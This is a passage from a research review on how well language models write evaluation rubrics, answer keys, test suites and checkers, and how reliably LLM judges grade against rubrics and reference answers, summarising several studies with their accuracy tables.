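When Zhang and colleagues replaced model-written rubrics with human ones, accuracy rose, which shows that model-written rubrics lead to wrong verdicts. But they examined only finished rubrics, so they can't tell whether the model failed to generate a missing criterion or generated it and then left it out. Generating up to 32 rubrics per task did not raise accuracy, which fits either explanation.

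Karkehabadi and colleagues looked at the candidate criteria before selection and found many of the ones missing from the selected rubrics. They did not grade any responses with those rubrics, so they can't tell how many verdicts the missing criteria would have changed. Their tests also suggest that generation matters. Adding a new way of searching the documents raised recall by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the existing ways raised it by at most 1.5.

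Both explanations may be right for different tasks. The contract value of $43.2 million is in the documents, so a model that reads them thoroughly will probably turn it into a criterion. In the savings question, the crucial requirement concerns missing information, and a model can generate many criteria about the calculation without generating one about whether it should be done at all. Applying the pool method to RubricBench would show how often the human criteria appear nowhere among several hundred candidates.

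### Searching for flawed answers

A developer can look for bad answers that the existing rubric accepts, instead of requesting more criteria. RubricArmor, a system by Yang and colleagues, does this by having a model write a response meant to satisfy the whole rubric while containing a serious defect. If the judge gives the response full marks and a separate model call confirms the defect, the system revises the rubric. The revision must lower the defective response's score, and a reviewing call must confirm that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

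In one example, the first rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the system adds a criterion for this error. Few real answers would contain this mistake, but the example shows how a concrete bad response can expose a missing criterion.

The revisions raised accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1% on the nine sets of response pairs mentioned above, while the best competing method reached 74.0%. The revised rubrics were hardly any longer (on one group of tasks, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

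Writing a deliberately flawed response was important for accuracy. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect.

The benefit also depends on the model that writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the method raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% for GLM-5.1. A stronger model may know the correct answer and write it into the rubric. If so, these scores partly measure the ability to solve the task.

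Rubricon, the system by Tkachenko and colleagues, combines several kinds of search. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics. The system keeps the draft that best separates responses by a strong model from responses by a weak one, and then adds and removes criteria in stages. To evaluate the result, Tkachenko and colleagues scored responses by eight models with both the generated rubric and an expert's rubric, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The averages over four benchmarks after each stage were:

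| Stage | Rank correlation | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Add requirements stated in the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Add criteria that expose deliberately bad responses | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Add what is missing from responses meant to satisfy the rubric | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

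A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Experts' rubrics are an imperfect standard, and Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one set of chemistry tasks because its criteria were vague or inconsistent. Even so, that correlation leaves a lot of disagreement about which responses are best.

The results of these stages also bear on the dispute over why criteria are missing. Adding criteria from the discarded drafts did not help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had already written the needed criteria and only had to select them. However, there were only four other drafts, which gave far fewer candidates than in the due diligence study. Checking the prompt for overlooked requirements did not help either, as one would expect if models already cover explicit requirements well and mainly miss unstated ones. The largest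 gain came from examining bad responses.

These gains did not clearly carry over to RubricBench. Among pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10, Rubricon's rubrics gave the better response the higher score 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for rubrics written by a coding agent with no prescribed procedure. The difference is well within the margin of error. Both Rubricon and RubricArmor rely on a model to identify the flaw in a bad response. If the model doesn't identify assuming an interest rate of 3% as a flaw, nothing prompts it to add a criterion against it.

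## Does reasoning before writing make a grader more complete?

In most of the experiments so far, the models wrote their lists and test suites in one pass. Developers can often have a model reason first, and set how much it reasons by choosing a low or high "effort". The most informative comparison changes only the reasoning and uses the same model and task. Few studies of grader writing make that comparison, and their results differ by kind of grader.

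### Lists with a stated rule

Chen and colleagues repeated their word-list experiment with reasoning switched on for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt again contained 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They used low effort and 120 lists. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Listing, no reasoning | Listing, with reasoning | Judging, no reasoning | Judging, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
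| GPT-5.1 | 0.673 | 0.976 | 0.932 | 0.984 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.881 | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.999 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.1 listed words about as well as it judged them. The gap between the two scores fell from 0.259 to 0.008, and the confidence interval for the smaller gap includes zero. Claude Opus 4.8's gap fell from 0.080 to 0.035, which is small but still reliably above zero. The comparison is not exactly matched, because the scores without reasoning come from the full set of 240 lists, but the lists are so similar that a different sample is very unlikely to explain a gain of 0.30.

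Suppose a model must list the words with double letters from a set of fifteen that begins "kettle, garden, planet, pillow". Without reasoning, it must go straight from "kettle" to "pillow", writing nothing about the two words in between. With reasoning, it can first write "kettle: tt, yes; garden: no; planet: no; pillow: ll, yes" and continue to the fifteenth word. Because it has then checked every word, it can complete the list by copying the ones marked "yes".

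Chen and colleagues infer from the scores that the models do something like this. Reasoning probably also makes the individual verdicts more accurate. GPT-5.1's lists with reasoning scored higher than its judgments without reasoning (0.976 versus 0.932), which would be hard to explain if reasoning only turned the task into a series of quick judgments.

Combining several lists written without reasoning is a poor substitute for reasoning. Chen and colleagues sampled 16 lists for each task, and together these still contained only about 80% of the correct words. A developer who can state the rule can also ask the model to write it as code, which takes less compute.

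### Test suites

For test suites, Chen and colleagues ran the same two models with and without reasoning on 80 HumanEval+ problems, again at low effort:

| Model | Reasoning | Correct programs accepted | Precision | F1 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 38.7% | 1.000 | 0.558 (0.42–0.67) |
| GPT-5.1 | On | 31.6% | 0.974 | 0.477 (0.34–0.60) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 49.0% | 0.963 | 0.650 (0.54–0.75) |
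| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 78.7% | 0.957 | 0.864 (0.79–0.92) |

When Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned before writing its test suites, the suites accepted far more correct programs, though they still rejected about a fifth of them. Precision stayed almost the same, so the improvement did not come from accepting more wrong programs.

GPT-5.1's F1 fell, but the two intervals overlap widely, so the result does not establish that reasoning made the suites worse. Each row depends on only 80 suites. If the correct programs were spread evenly over the problems, GPT-5.1's loss would amount to about six suites and Claude Opus 4.8's gain to about 24. Comparing the suites problem by problem would be a more sensitive test than checking whether the intervals overlap.

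One possible reason for GPT-5.1's result is that reasoning also gives a model more chances to invent requirements. In the word-counting example, a model that reasons can number the words in its test sentence and avoid the miscount. But it can also consider what the function should do with a number instead of a string, and add a test that requires an error. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 may have over-specified more when it reasoned, although they don't claim to have shown it. Their 900-token limit on a suite's visible text could also have contributed. If reasoning led to longer suites, some could have been cut off mid-line and crashed.

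Because GPT-5.1 ran at low effort, it is unclear whether more reasoning would help it. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) includes higher settings on a larger task, writing tests for a whole class (a bundle of related functions and data). It compares GPT-5.2 without reasoning and at medium effort, Gemini 3 Flash at low and high effort, and two Claude models with and without extended thinking. It assumes that more reasoning can make generated code more complete but does not guarantee that a test suite will run. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* also runs models such as Claude 4 Sonnet with and without reasoning, but it mainly studies what happens when the code under test is faulty.

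The evidence is clearer that reasoning helps models find inputs that expose bugs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) asked models to write a test that would make a particular faulty program fail. The models did significantly better when the prompt told them to work step by step than when it asked for the test directly. The experiment didn't measure whether reasoning reduces the rejection of correct programs, the larger problem in the suites of Chen and colleagues.

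### Checkers written by agents

An agent that writes a checker already works over many steps, so the comparison here is between less and more reasoning. Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write checkers for all 222 tasks at low and high effort, in the common harness and in Claude Code:

| Harness | Effort | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harness | Low | 64.0% | 95.0% | 59.0 |
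| Common harness | High | 66.8% | 92.7% | 59.5 |
| Claude Code | Low | 67.2% | 93.3% | 60.5 |
| Claude Code | High | 66.6% | 92.6% | 59.2 |

High effort changed the score by +0.5 points in the common harness and −1.3 in Claude Code. Yin and colleagues generated only one set of checkers for each condition, so differences this small could be due to chance. The totals also conceal larger changes in opposite directions. The effect of high effort on each type of task, in points, was:

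| Task type | Common harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | +3.9 | −0.6 |
| Simulated settings | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Code repairs | +3.8 | +1.4 |

On function calls in the common harness, high effort raised the score but led to 62 more wrong verdicts overall. The high-effort checkers accepted 63 more valid cases than the low-effort checkers and newly rejected none. But they also accepted 128 invalid cases that the low-effort checkers had rejected, and rejected only three that the low-effort checkers had accepted. The score still rose because it gives the valid and invalid groups equal weight, although the function-call tasks have three times as many invalid cases (2,214) as valid ones (734). In training, where a model may make many wrong attempts for each correct one, the high-effort checkers could easily be the worse choice.

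High effort had a much clearer effect on how the agents used their environment. On the simulated and code tasks, each agent had to divide its 20 allowed runs between exploring the task and testing its draft. High effort raised the number of agents that hit this limit from 4 to 77 out of 127 in the common harness, and from 21 to 98 in Claude Code. On the 32 customer-service tasks in the common harness, 30 agents at high effort hit the limit before writing any of the checker, so they could no longer test a draft on a complete solution in the environment. At low effort, no agents hit it that early.

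This may explain part of the drop in scores in the simulated settings, but not all of it. Only 80 of the 127 tasks are simulated settings, so in Claude Code at least 18 of the agents that hit the limit were working on code repairs, where high effort raised the score slightly. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit would show how much it matters.

Reasoning may help more than these results suggest. Claude Opus 4.8's checkers did much better in Claude Code than in the common harness. Thinking was on, with high effort, in the surviving Claude Code records, and off in the older common-harness records that list a thinking setting. Reasoning could account for part of the gain, but the two harnesses also have different prompts and tools.

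### Rubrics

The available experiments on rubrics vary the number of drafts and revisions. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of model-written rubrics sampled per task on RubricBench, where a judge uses a rubric to choose the better of two responses. Sampling more rubrics did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with four rubrics per task and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%.

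Revising the rubric made equally little difference. Over successive rounds, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% and then 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%. With 1,147 pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so these differences are best treated as no change.

Adding human criteria made the judges much more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues gave them random selections from the human rubrics, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with up to eight, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Two randomly chosen human criteria therefore helped Gemini-3-Flash far more than 32 rubrics written by a model.

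Repeated drafts by one model probably tend to share its omissions, such as the missing interest rate in the savings question.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning capacity is not the main limitation, because the gap between human-written and model-written rubrics is about as large for recent reasoning models as for others. This evidence is suggestive, but the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not compare rubrics written by the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Revising a finished rubric is also different from thinking about the user's situation before writing the first criterion.

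### Stated rules and inferred requirements

Chen and colleagues attribute their results to whether the prompt contains a rule for the model to carry out. The word-list prompts contain one, but the description of a function usually doesn't, and extra reasoning steps don't help if they start from a wrong interpretation.

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) provides some independent support. An execution path is the sequence of branches a program takes as it runs. The models were given a path and had to find an input that would make the program follow it. For example, suppose a program loops once for each character in its input, and the path has five loops and takes the branch for a space on the third. The input "ab cd" would work. All five reasoning models did better than every non-reasoning model. The best, o4-mini, succeeded 65.6% of the time, while some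 small non-reasoning models succeeded less than 15% of the time.

When the researchers removed the number of loop repetitions from the path, the non-reasoning models' accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. The reasoning models' accuracy fell more but remained higher. This may be because reasoning helps most when the model has exact steps to follow, but the larger drop could also reflect the reasoning models' higher starting accuracy. The study also compares different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning.

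The explanation fits the other results less well. It doesn't account for why reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1 on the same 80 problems. If it were right, high effort should also help most with function calls, where the instruction largely determines the correct answer, but there the change was positive in one harness and slightly negative in the other. The losses in the simulated settings do fit the explanation, since those tasks depend heavily on policies and permitted alternatives, but the limit on running code could also have caused them.

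Writing a test suite also involves both kinds of work. Once a model has understood a function correctly, it can calculate the output for a given input by following steps, and reasoning should make this more reliable. Deciding whether the function should raise an error on unsuitable input requires interpretation. If the explanation is right, suites written with reasoning should contain fewer miscalculated values than suites written without it, but about as many invented requirements. Sorting the faults in the 80 suites from each condition would test this directly. Another test would keep the word lists but replace the stated rule with examples of words that satisfy it, so that the model had to infer the rule before applying it.

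### Synonyms

Chen and colleagues did not test whether reasoning produces more complete synonym lists. That experiment would be useful because no simple rule can generate such lists. Reasoning might still help a model find more synonyms by trying candidates in the example sentence or working through related meanings, but the model would have no way to check that the list was complete.

One of the paper's experiments tested whether extra computation helps without reasoning. Each Qwen2.5 model wrote ten varied lists for a task, combined them, and then judged each word separately to remove the wrong ones. (The paper's results table labels this as the word-list task, but the description and the one-shot scores match the synonym task.) The combined lists contained at most 55% of the correct words. For the 72B model, combining the lists raised recall from 0.42 to 0.49 but lowered precision from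 0.12 to 0.045. Judging each word then raised precision only to 0.094 and also removed some correct words, which left an F1 of 0.143, compared with 0.168 for a single list. Only the 14B model improved its F1, from 0.192 to 0.207.

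## Why do reviewers miss what a key leaves out?

Developers often have a model review a key before they use it, to catch the writer's mistakes. This works much better for wrong entries than for missing ones. The faulty key for the number task in the first section should contain every whole number from 20 to 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5, but it includes 52 and leaves out 35, 51 and 70. A reviewer going down the list will reach 52, find that neither 3 nor 5 divides it, and cross it out. Checking 51 is just as easy, but because it isn't on the list, the reviewer has to think of it first, which the writer of the key failed to do.

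### What a limited review can establish

Chen and colleagues turn this observation into a formal argument. Suppose a reviewer can ask a perfect judge whether any candidate answer is correct. The reviewer can find every wrong entry by submitting each entry in the key. To find the missing answers, the reviewer must submit candidates from outside the key, and many tasks have far more of those than anyone can check.

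Suppose the key for the word task, "something that serves as a model for making copies", contains only "archetype" and "original". The judge confirms both. The reviewer then tries a thousand other words, such as "copy" and "template", and the judge rejects them all. The reviewer would see the same verdicts whether the acceptable set were {archetype, original} or {archetype, original, pilot}, as long as "pilot" was not among the thousand words. The reviewer therefore can't tell from these verdicts whether the key is complete.

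The same holds for any key with more outside candidates than the reviewer has checks. Let x be a candidate that the reviewer never checked, and let S₁ be an acceptable set that fits all the verdicts and does not contain x. Then S₂ = S₁ ∪ {x} also fits them. Choosing the candidates cleverly doesn't help, because the reviewer sees the same verdicts in both cases and so chooses the same next candidate.

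Random checks provide little assurance either. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about school exercises, estimates that a blank in a sentence has about 2^15, or 32,768, candidate words. If one correct word is missing from a key, a thousand random checks have about a 3% chance of finding it.

The argument doesn't apply when the reviewer can check every candidate. The number task has 61 candidates, and 27 of them are in the key, so 34 further checks would reveal every omission. The argument also doesn't apply when the reviewer has outside information about the set of acceptable answers. Someone who works out that 29 numbers qualify, and finds 26 correct ones in the key, knows that three are missing but still has to search for them.

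These limits apply to people as well as models, but they only concern proving that a key is complete. A reviewer who can't make enough checks to prove that may still notice a missing answer. Anyone who happens to think of "pilot" needs only one check to confirm the omission. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the language knowledge that underlies early reading, found gaps in its own keys because many models kept giving a valid synonym that the keys did not list. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers notice gaps without such help.

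### Planted errors

Chen and colleagues planted errors in keys for 240 WordNet meanings. They prepared three versions of each key: WordNet's exact list, the list with two related but wrong words added, and the list with two correct words removed. They gave the reviewing model the definition, an example sentence and one version of the key, and asked it which words it would remove and which it would add. It got credit for a planted error only if it listed the wrong word for removal or the missing word for addition.

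The edits that the models proposed for the clean keys served as a measure of false alarms:

| Reviewer | Wrong entries caught | Missing answers recovered | Removals per clean key | Additions per clean key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.706 | 0.100 | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.860 | 0.148 | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.860 | 0.375 | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The 7B model caught wrong entries seven times as often as it recovered missing answers, and the 14B model almost six times as often. Both models proposed more than one addition per clean key, so a shortage of proposals doesn't explain the difference. When a key was missing an answer, their additions seldom included it.

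The 72B model recovered more of the missing answers, but it also proposed an average of 5.46 additions to each clean key. WordNet lists three to eight words for these meanings, so accepting every suggestion would typically double a key of five. Some of the additions are probably real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so 5.46 is probably an overestimate of the errors. A developer would still have to sort the good suggestions from the bad.

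The models also proposed removing many correct words. The 7B model proposed 2.06 removals per clean key, at least a quarter of the entries, and a reviewer that deletes so freely will remove some planted errors by chance. Guessing is much less likely to find a missing answer, because the reviewer has to choose it from the whole vocabulary rather than from a list of at most ten words. The raw rates therefore reflect both how well a model recognises errors and how readily it edits.

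### Allowing for false alarms

To separate the two, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 and corrected for its false alarms. Let D be the detection rate for a planted error, and F the share of clean keys on which the reviewer makes an edit of the same kind. The corrected score is

d = D − F

They reused the synonym keys, along with 114 keys for the 15-word lists with rules such as "contains a double letter". For the rule-based keys, GPT-5.1 received the rule and all 15 words.

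| Keys | Planted error | D | F | d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Wrong entries | 0.943 | 0.640 | +0.303 (0.215 to 0.395) |
| Rule-based | Missing answers | 0.636 | 0.544 | +0.092 (−0.013 to 0.197) |
| Synonyms | Wrong entries | 0.858 | 0.654 | +0.204 (0.133 to 0.273) |
| Synonyms | Missing answers | 0.569 | 0.842 | −0.273 (−0.337 to −0.208) |

GPT-5.1 found most errors of both kinds, but it also proposed changes to most of the clean keys, so its uncorrected scores overstate how well it reviews. On the rule-based keys, its corrected score for wrong entries is well above zero. The interval for missing answers includes zero, so the model may have been adding words out of habit rather than finding gaps. The difference between the two scores is more certain than either score, because their intervals do not overlap and an earlier run put them in the same order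 (0.276 for wrong entries and 0.039 for missing answers).

The score of −0.273 on synonyms means that a proposed addition is no sign that the key is incomplete, at least by WordNet's standard. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 searches for synonyms worse than a random guesser would, because D gives credit only for the particular words that the researchers removed, whereas F counts a clean key if the reviewer adds anything at all. A reviewer that recovered every missing synonym but added something to 84.2% of clean keys would score only 0.158.

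The argument about certification can't explain the result on the rule-based keys. All the candidates were on the page, and no key left more than 13 of them unlisted, so GPT-5.1 could have checked every one. It had also scored well when judging words one at a time. Apparently it did not go through the unlisted words one by one when reviewing a key.

### Omissions in other texts

Models have similar trouble with omissions from ordinary documents. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify what is missing from an edited text when they also have the original. They did poorly, and did worse when there were fewer omissions. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved the results substantially. The paper's explanation is that a language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and a gap contains no token to attend to. If this is right, it applies to keys too,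 because a wrongly included 52 is a token in the prompt and an omitted 51 is not.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in models that check medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The flawed note left out a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. The researchers gave the judges a transcript of the consultation and measured how often they scored the flawed note below the sound one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

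Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges detect omissions well enough to be useful. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, so that they checked for specific facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. Even so, the two methods that did this flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Both methods also need a transcript to supply the facts, and a reviewer of a synonym key has no equivalent document.

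It is less clear whether people have the same weakness. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* describes consumer research showing that people tend to judge by the information in front of them and ignore what is absent, although a cue that something may be missing helps. But Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is characteristic of machine judges.

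The physicians may have done well because they knew what a medical note normally contains and could use that knowledge as a checklist. A teacher reviewing a vocabulary key has no such list of expected synonyms. Neither line of research included people reviewing answer keys, so neither shows how a teacher would compare with GPT-5.1.

### Review that only deletes

A cautious developer might let the reviewer delete entries but not add any, since models propose so many doubtful additions. If the reviewer deletes a set D of entries, all of them wrong, the new key is

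Ŝ_new = Ŝ \ D

where the backslash means "without". The number of correct entries, |Ŝ ∩ S*|, stays the same, and so does the size of the acceptable set. Recall is one divided by the other, so it can't change. Precision rises because the key gets shorter. In the number task, deleting 52 raises precision from 26/27 to 1 and leaves recall at 26/29. Further rounds have nothing left to delete, and 35, 51 and 70 are still missing.

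Real reviewers also delete correct entries, which lowers recall. If the reviewer crosses out 45 along with 52, recall falls to 25/29, or 0.862. The false alarms in the planted-error experiment suggest this would happen often. Removing two words from a complete key of five would cut its recall to 0.6, though the shorter key might look more rigorous.

Repeated deletion tends to leave keys too strict but test suites too lenient, because removing a test never makes a suite stricter. Chen and colleagues measured detection only on keys, so their results don't show how often reviewers overlook a missing test. In a related problem, many agents that tested their own checkers tried only solutions the checkers already allowed.

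### Keys for school exercises

The same team also has data from a system that wrote English exercises for American schools. A commercial evaluator, itself based on a language model, used more than 100 criteria to grade 43,227 exercises written by ten language models. A multiple-choice exercise comes with its own options, but a fill-in-the-blank exercise needs a key that lists every acceptable answer.

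Of the 2,586 fill-in exercises that failed, the evaluator faulted 316 for a missing answer and 33 for a wrongly included one. It faulted the other 2,237 for different problems. A common one was a blank that was too easy for the exercise's difficulty label.

However, the diagnoses are unreliable. When the evaluator graded the same exercises again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts on fill-in items, compared with 96% of its passes. Chen and colleagues therefore rely only on the ratio's direction, not its size.

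Even the direction is uncertain, because a consistent bias in the evaluator could produce a ratio of ten to one, though random inconsistency probably would not. In the planted-error experiments, model reviewers proposed additions to many complete keys, and an evaluator with the same tendency would report missing answers where there were none. The evaluator could also overlook real omissions, as the reviewers did, so the true ratio could be lower or higher.

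Models from other developers gave partly similar diagnoses. Chen, Lin and colleagues had three of them re-grade a sample without seeing the original verdicts. GPT-5.1 rejected 13 fill-in exercises that the commercial evaluator had passed, and cited an incomplete key for 12 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 31 such exercises and cited an incomplete key for 18. Qwen3-235B accepted 99 of the 100 fill-in exercises in the main part of the sample. The three models agreed only weakly with the commercial evaluator on which exercises to reject, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.13 at the failure rate seen in practice, and agreed little better with one another. They may also share a tendency to suggest additions. Chen and colleagues estimate that people could settle the question by classifying 50 to 100 of the failures without seeing the evaluator's labels, but nobody had done so when the papers appeared.

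The deployment is also weak evidence about deletion-only review. Chen and colleagues say that its review stage behaved as their argument predicts, with wrong inclusions falling and omissions rising each round. But the reviewer described in the companion paper was told to add entries as well as delete doubtful ones. It had to think of three to five words that an expert might write and add any that fitted.

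After changes to the writing rules, such as an instruction to accept only the standard academic term, wrong inclusions fell from 8 to 3 and omissions rose from 2 to 4. The audit covered 10 to 12 failing exercises per round, from one school grade and one model. Deleting wrong entries would not have changed the number of omissions, so the stricter rules probably led the model to write narrower keys, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

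### Aids that might help

In the planted-error experiment on synonyms, the reviewer had only the task and the key. Chen and colleagues name several aids that they did not test. One is to tell the reviewer how many correct answers there are, which would show that a key is too short but not which words are missing. A checklist of categories could narrow the search. For the task "name a musical instrument", it might list strings, woodwind, brass and percussion, so the reviewer could see if a key had no brass instruments.

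Independent reviewers could also help, because each might think of different candidates. Chen and colleagues did not compare their single reviewer with several models or with models that can look things up. Adding models would help less the more their omissions overlap. In the study by Pan and colleagues, some questions got no complete answer from any of the 32 models, so even a large panel would probably miss some answers. With better aids, the six- or sevenfold difference in the smaller Qwen models might shrink considerably.

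## Is it more reliable to have a model judge each answer?

The models tested by Chen and colleagues scored higher when they judged single words, numbers and programs than when they wrote lists or test suites, which supports using a model as a judge. But those models judged short candidates against a clear rule or description. Developers also ask judges to compare answers with a reference, or to check a rubric against a record of tens of thousands of words, and they pay for every verdict. Another finding also seems to be evidence against judging.

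### Writing assertions and judging them

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) found that models are better at writing test assertions than at judging them. An oracle is the part of a test that checks whether the program behaved correctly. The researchers took tests that EvoSuite, the conventional test generator, had produced for 24 open-source Java projects, and split each one into an assertion and a prefix, which sets up the test and calls the method.

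In the writing task, a model received the method's code and the prefix and wrote one assertion. The assertion counted as correct if it compiled and passed on the original program. In the judging task, the model received the same material plus an assertion, and labeled the assertion correct or incorrect in one word. The code was either the original or a copy with a small deliberate bug, and the assertion was either right or wrong, giving four conditions.

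With the fullest of three prompts, which included the whole class and its documentation, accuracy was:

| Model | Writing, correct code | Judging, correct code | Judging, all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4% | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.9% | 68.2% | 67.5% |
| Codestral | 69.2% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

On correct code, writing beat judging for every model and every prompt, by 1 to 14 percentage points. Over all four conditions, the exceptions were Codestral, a model specialised in code, which was marginally better at judging, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which was also marginally better at judging with the two shorter prompts.

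Konstantinou and colleagues caution that writing assertions and judging them are not directly comparable tasks, and the differences between the tasks explain most of the conflict with Chen and colleagues. A model that writes an assertion can choose an easy one. For the word-counting function from the section on tests, it could assert that the count is not negative, which is true but almost useless. A judge must assess whatever assertion it is given, and the wrong ones in this study were plausible mistakes that a model had made in the writing task.

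However, some of the assertions the models wrote were nontrivial. The researchers also had the models write five assertions per prefix, then took the ones that passed and ran them on programs with deliberate bugs. These assertions caught 18% to 21% of the bugs, compared with 17% to 20% for EvoSuite's assertions on the same prefixes.

The writers also saw code known to be correct, so they could work out what it returned and write that down, whereas the models in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had only a description. One wrong assertion can invalidate a whole suite, so 77% accuracy per assertion is compatible with the low acceptance rates Chen and colleagues measured for suites.

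Finally, judging an assertion differs from judging a program. To decide whether 3 is the right word count for a sentence, a model has to work out the expected output, and models often get this step wrong when they write tests. Some of the judges also seem to have misunderstood the question. When the researchers asked the model to explain its judgments, the reason it gave was often that a correct assertion was too vague to be a useful test.

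The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Writing one assertion that fits the visible code is easier than assessing somebody else's assertion, but this doesn't mean that a model-written test suite grades programs better than a judge does.

### Judges that see faulty code

More seriously, the same study found that judges rejected more of the correct assertions when the code had a bug. With the fullest prompt, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of correct assertions when shown correct code and 39% when shown buggy code. A later revision of the study added GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, whose acceptance rate fell from 92% to 65%.

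Careful reasoning about the code doesn't help if the judge takes the code as the definition of correct behaviour. For example, a judge that carefully traces the faulty word-counting program will get 3 for "red" and "blue" with two spaces between them, and may reject a correct assertion that expects 2.

Konstantinou and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4o-mini, but neither changed the pattern. In one version they warned the model that the code might be buggy, and in the other they had it summarise the method before judging.

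Descriptive names did help the judge, which can infer what the developer intended from a name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath". On a separate set of tests written by developers, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1% when the researchers replaced the names of tests and variables with labels such as "test0" and "var1".

A judge that grades programs always sees the program, so it could accept a bug as intended behaviour for the same reason. This experiment tested only judgments of assertions, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

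### References that conflict with the judge's knowledge

For questions with short answers, developers often give the judge a reference answer. The judge then only has to decide whether the candidate answer means the same thing. This is useful because a literal comparison would reject "JFK" when the reference is "John F. Kennedy".

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow the reference answer. The researchers replaced the references in four question sets with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible wrong answer, or Joyce John II, a name chosen at random from the other answers. For every question, they also prepared one candidate answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. The judge was supposed to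 accept whichever candidate matched the reference it had received.

The largest losses were on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random replacements. Accuracy for five of the 13 judges was:

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

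Half the candidates match the reference, so a judge that always answered "incorrect" would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored lower, so it must also have accepted some candidates that contradicted the reference.

The judges could compare an answer with the reference when the reference didn't conflict with their own knowledge. When a judge's own answer to a question differed from the original reference, Lee and colleagues used the judge's answer as the replacement reference, and accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy also fell less on questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge's own knowledge is presumably weaker.

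Changing the prompt only partly solved the problem. On SciQ with random replacements, firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to work step by step increased the loss to 66.2. With plausible replacements, asking it to work step by step reduced the loss on all four question sets.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't remove the weakness. Their results for Llama and Qwen models of different sizes fit that conclusion, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any question set, so the problem may be small for the strongest current judges.

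Ignoring a reference is also not always a fault. This experiment measures whether judges follow the reference, not whether their verdicts are true. If a key for the number task wrongly includes 52, a judge that overrules it gives the right verdict. Overruling is harmful when the reference contains correct information that the judge lacks, such as who holds an office that changed hands after the judge was trained. A judge that follows the reference as closely as GPT-5 does is a good choice if the key is sound, but it will also reproduce the key's mistakes.

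### References that the judge writes itself

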